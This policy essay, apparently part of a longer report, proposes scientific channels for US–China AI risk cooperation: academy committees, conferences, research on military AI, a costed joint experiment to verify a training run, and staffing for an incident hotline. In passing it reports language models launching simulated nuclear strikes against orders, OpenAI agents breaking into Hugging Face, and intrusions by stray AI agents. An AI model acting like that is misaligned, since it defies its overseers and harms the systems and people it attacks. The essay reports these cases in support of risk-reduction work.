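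Officials seem to have heard the advice to slow AI down and overruled it. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than a thousand AI company employees had already supported coordinated pacing when the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Clayton gave a similar reason. Both men were making a judgement about China, on which AI researchers have no special authority, and their argument could hold even if the danger is real. Trump's view is harder to classify, because he has called warnings about AI safety a hoax but has also said that the technology needs watching.

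A small survey suggests that informed officials and AI specialists can disagree about what US–China talks could achieve. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China and six participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues to rate 12 possible topics for talks between the two countries. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly all 12. The survey is weak evidence because Kimmel found most of these people through his own contacts, but it does show that someone can accept the experts' view of the danger and still doubt their view of what diplomacy can achieve.

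Better evidence would come from records of what officials heard before they decided. Historians can follow Isidor Rabi's argument with Lewis Strauss in front of Eisenhower because the government later published a memorandum of it. Similar records from 2026 may stay closed for decades, but the Super Intelligence Force's report could offer some clues if the White House publishes it. If the report set out independent test results and then explained why keeping ahead of China mattered more, that would suggest that officials had overruled the experts. If it relied on conflicting answers to the same technical question, the experts' disagreement probably mattered. If it described the risks only as the companies do, that would suggest that officials had lacked independent advice.

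A more direct test of Bessent's argument would be a Chinese offer of a pause that inspectors could verify. If Washington still refused, his stated reason would no longer explain the refusal.

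## Proposals for a standing scientific role

If China offered a pause that inspectors could verify, both governments would want advice from scientists who had already tested the inspection methods together. No organisation is responsible for that joint testing. IDAIS produces statements, China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, and neither government has said who will staff the new incident channel. The table lists seven proposals and the gap each would fill.

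| Proposal | Part it would supply | Who must act | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee between national academies | Regular contact abroad, with a route to officials | The American and Chinese academies | Travel and a small staff |
| New Pugwash for AI | Contact abroad | A convener whom both sides respect | Meetings and a secretariat |
| Asilomar meetings | Contact between AI companies and weapons experts | The organisers and the companies | A yearly conference |
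| Nobel laureates' assembly | Public attention that may open doors to officials | Laureates, then governments | An occasional large meeting |
| Research on military AI | An agreed way of checking claims | AI researchers and their funders | Research grants |
| Joint US–China experiment | An agreed way of checking claims | Scientists in both countries, with official permission | About $1.5 million in computing, plus staff and equipment |
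| Technical staff for the incident channel | A state technical body, with access to officials in a crisis | The two governments | About ten specialists in each country |

### A committee between national academies

The US National Academy of Sciences created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in May 1980. The Academy had suspended most of its exchanges with Moscow a few months earlier, after the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov. Marvin Goldberger, the president of the California Institute of Technology, led the committee's 16 members. According to a Soviet Academy letter translated in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016), the Americans wanted to pass recommendations to their own governments "without giving them excessive publicity".

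In the 1960s, the chemist Paul Doty ran a similar committee, a forerunner of this one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control* identifies his Soviet counterpart as Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior academician. After talks with American scientists in 1964, Millionshchikov helped persuade his government to accept the ABM Treaty.

The new committee met its Soviet counterpart about twice a year from June 1981. Members on both sides had access to their countries' leaders. The National Academy's president, Frank Press, had been President Carter's science adviser, and Evgeny Velikhov came to chair the Soviet group. In March 1983 the two groups discussed a ban on weapons in space. Velikhov told Spencer that Richard Garwin then outlined a treaty in letters to Yuri Andropov, before the Soviet Union halted anti-satellite tests that August. The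 Soviet Union also proposed a treaty at the United Nations, and von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that the draft owed a good deal to a model treaty by Garwin and another American physicist, Kurt Gottfried.

Velikhov and von Hippel both took part in these contacts and may give them too much credit. But a government did borrow from a text that scientists wrote, which is better evidence of influence than there is so far for IDAIS.

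The committee added talks with China in 1988 and with India a decade later. It also published studies of the test ban, the disposal of bomb material and American nuclear policy, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control*. The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* lists the nuclear weapons establishment and military cyber institutes among the committee's Chinese partners. An AI committee could therefore begin with people who already know one another.

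The wider exchanges between the American and Soviet academies give an idea of the cost. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) reports that in the mid-1980s the US government offered about $400,000 a year (roughly $1.2 million today) for 50 person-months of visits in each direction. A private foundation added $3 million for ten years of work with Soviet and Chinese colleagues. CBRNE Central, a trade site, reports that a Pentagon agency later planned to fund up to three meetings a year with Russian and Chinese scientists on verifying nuclear treaties.

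An academy committee's main weakness would be its limited knowledge of the newest models. Academies elect people for past work, and few members have trained a frontier model. The committee would need younger members who had recently left AI companies and sold their shares.

### Conferences and declarations

In 2023 Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called for a new Pugwash movement for AI in *AI's Pugwash Moment*. Slaughter had run policy planning at the State Department, and Chehadé had led ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. They noted that scores of efforts to govern AI already existed, so the movement would connect the people involved, help them agree on measures and press for wide adoption. Their model for harmonising regulation was the internet, where networks of engineers, companies and other groups write many of the rules together.

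The internet is a doubtful precedent because computers must follow common rules to exchange data, whereas a company can sell an AI model without agreeing with anyone about safety. IDAIS, which began in 2023 after Slaughter and Chehadé made their proposal, already does much of what they wanted from scientists. A second forum would be most useful if it attracted the company researchers and sceptics who rarely sign IDAIS statements. Slaughter and Chehadé did not say who should convene it. Chehadé (2024) was still making the case a year later in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*.

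In April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies held a meeting in Pacific Grove, California, for more than 100 people from universities, governments, American national laboratories and AI companies. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) describe the aim as restraint before a technology becomes militarised or hard to restrict. They think AI developers, governments and weapons experts each see only part of the problem and have no standing forum for comparing what they know. The organisers published seven principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a duty on AI developers to help foresee risks. They plan a second meeting for April 2027 with a UN research institute and a Berkeley laboratory.

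The organisers call this the Asilomar process, after the nearby 1975 conference where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA experiments. The US government soon turned much of that agreement into rules for the research it funded. Most of the biologists depended on its grants, so they had a strong reason to comply. AI companies do not depend on research grants, so a new agreement would need some other means of enforcement. Shaw and colleagues say that several leading AI companies and several states have endorsed a continuing process, without naming them. They admit that the first meeting mostly attracted people who already thought AI would affect global security.

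The Nobel laureates' assemblies had more famous participants. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts organised the first, on nuclear war, in Chicago in July 2025, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). The second, held on papal land at Castel Gandolfo on 14–16 July 2026, also covered AI. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that it had more than 200 participants, including experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

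Their Rome Declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It also opposes fully automated self-improvement by AI unless people can monitor and halt it. It includes no test of compliance for either request, and governments could argue for years about what counts as reckless. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration a useful start whose value depends on what follows.

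Large meetings can still influence the people who attend them. Velikhov told Spencer that he met scientists from about 36 academies at a Vatican meeting in 1981, and that what they said about nuclear war was extremely important to him. He was already advising the Soviet government when he attended. The 2026 assembly may have influenced someone with similar access, though nobody can plan for that.

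### Research on military AI

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) calls for researchers to do more than attend meetings. Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but write in a personal capacity. They argue that diplomats cannot limit military AI until someone defines the dangerous abilities and finds ways to detect them. Their nuclear example is the 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons they emitted.

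They suggest testing whether limits on computing power would work better for military AI than for AI in general. They expect risk to rise more predictably with computing power in military systems. This may be wrong for many weapons, since a drone can choose targets with a small model. Their proposal to include AI models as members of an epistemic community is premature, given the bias that the Hugging Face investigators found in the model they used.

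A good starting point for joint research is the evidence on whether language models escalate conflicts. In one 2024 experiment, researchers had five language models act as leaders of rival countries, and all five escalated the conflict. A 2025 study of 12 models found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. AI companies have since replaced most of these models, so the results may no longer hold. Chinese and American teams could cheaply repeat both studies on current open-weight models and publish the results side by side.

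### A joint test on a harmless training run

A joint experiment on verification would give both governments an error rate measured by both sides, which neither has now. Chinese scholars have shown interest in such work. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, urges scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to build technical means of checking safety claims before demanding political trust. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that rivals have good reason to share verification technology, since every country gains if all adopt the same standard. It cites the 1988 nuclear experiment as a precedent.

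The experiment could use a small model whose design and training data are already public. Training compute is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens would take about 5.9×10^21 FLOP. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 17,000 times higher. The training run would take about 64 hours on 64 chips that each perform an effective 4×10^14 operations a second. It would cost about $12,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour.

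Each country would provide one cluster, and the teams would take turns as operator and inspector. The experiment could proceed as follows:

1. The operator declares the model, the data and the computing it will use.
2. A neutral scientist draws a sealed card that tells the operator to be honest or to cheat, for example by training a second model or using undeclared data.
3. The inspectors record power use, collect hashes of the saved model, and re-run a few randomly chosen parts of the training.
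4. The inspectors publish their verdict before anyone opens the card.

If the operators cheated in 60 of 120 runs and the inspectors caught them every time, the inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that they would miss fewer than 5 per cent of similar attempts (1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049). With only 20 attempts, all caught, the limit would be about 14 per cent. The 60 honest runs would show how often inspectors raise false alarms. All 120 runs would take a little over five months on the two clusters and cost about $1.5 million in computing, plus the cost of engineers and measuring equipment.

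This error rate would cover only the kinds of cheating that the operators tried, and a method that works on 64 chips may fail on 30,000. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on how to add new results, which the Geneva experts failed to do in 1958. The Chinese cluster could use Chinese chips, which would avoid some American export controls and show whether the method works on both countries' hardware. Washington might still have to license the measuring equipment, and Beijing would have to let its researchers take part.

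Engineers are already building some of the tools. Amodo is developing a pilot system for re-running computations. Harack and colleagues think that with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. They would use special hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. The two small clusters could serve as early models of that trusted data centre.

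American and Soviet scientists worked in a similar order in the late 1980s. About 20 American and ten Soviet analysts began a joint research project on verification, with American foundations funding the American side. They calculated how much radiation a warhead should give off, and in July 1989 other teams measured a real one at the Black Sea. Von Hippel reports that the readings differed from the calculations in two important ways. One Soviet team failed to detect the warhead from a passing ship, while another detected its neutrons from a helicopter up to 70 metres away. A joint AI test should publish its failures in the same way.

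### Technical staff for the incident channel

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed safeguards to keep the United States or China from mistaking an AI malfunction for an attack. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wanted a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed their proposals.

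A hotline needs people who can interpret the evidence. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people working 35 hours a week, so a country that always wanted both an AI specialist and a cyber specialist on duty would need ten. At an assumed $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $3 million a year. That is nearly a third of the annual budget of the American AI testing centre, so the staff would need separate funding. They would also need the legal power to obtain records from AI companies immediately. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* mentions the lack of private-sector involvement as one weakness of the planned channel.

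Washington and Moscow set a Cold War precedent in 1988 when they opened the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange notices about missile launches and other military activity around the clock. For a first trial, scientists could send both countries' staff the same records of past intrusions, some by stray AI agents and some by human hackers, and measure how quickly and accurately the staff told the two apart. A Chinese expert whose views AI Safety in China summarises has suggested similar joint or parallel exercises.

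### Leaks, capture, delay and empty talk

Joint work could leak valuable secrets. In the Black Sea test, about 20 minutes of gamma-ray readings revealed that the warhead's uranium was highly enriched and that some of it had probably been through a reactor. Using a public model would avoid most of this problem, because neither side would learn anything new from its weights or data. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) says that research on measuring training compute is unlikely to advance AI capabilities, but that visits to data centres could expose the centres' security systems. The teams should therefore work on separate clusters, away from commercial and military ones.

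States can also capture a scientific body. In December 1980 the Soviet party leadership approved the first talks between the academies on condition that it could confirm the Soviet delegates and their instructions. At a virology workshop later in the decade, Americans found the Soviet science disappointing, and only afterwards learned that scientists from a large secret programme with relevant expertise had not attended. A government can therefore keep relevant work out of scientific meetings. But Soviet scientists were still useful despite state control. In February 1988 some of them brought a paper to a joint workshop. It found no technical basis for Gorbachev's recent claim that his country could detect nuclear weapons on ships without boarding them. Chinese scientists may have less freedom to contradict Xi, which is another reason to rely on measurements that outsiders can repeat.

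To guard against capture by companies, a committee could question company engineers without giving them a vote, refuse money from AI developers and publish its members' shareholdings. It would then need funding from foundations or governments, which have their own interests, but it could at least take money from several of them.

Delay may be the most serious objection. The academies' committee took more than three years to get from its founding to the Soviet halt in anti-satellite tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face almost exactly three years after Slaughter and Chehadé called for a new Pugwash. Most verification methods also need years of research, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, although many would be useful for domestic regulation even without a treaty. Governments should not wait for any of these bodies before imposing safeguards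 at home. Small projects can still move quickly. For example, American seismologists had a station running in Kazakhstan six weeks after the agreement that allowed it.

Finally, talks can replace action. The Asilomar and Rome meetings together produced 13 principles, and a government can praise a principle without changing anything. Funders could guard against this by renewing a new committee's funding for a second year only if it has published a joint measurement.

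Measurements are harder for officials to ignore, and some officials have opposed them for that reason. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, who worked in the Pentagon under Reagan, explained that his office opposed the Kazakh seismic project because the office's main public argument against a test ban was the difficulty of verifying it. American officials who say that China would cheat on an AI pause might also be reluctant to license an experiment that could prove them wrong.
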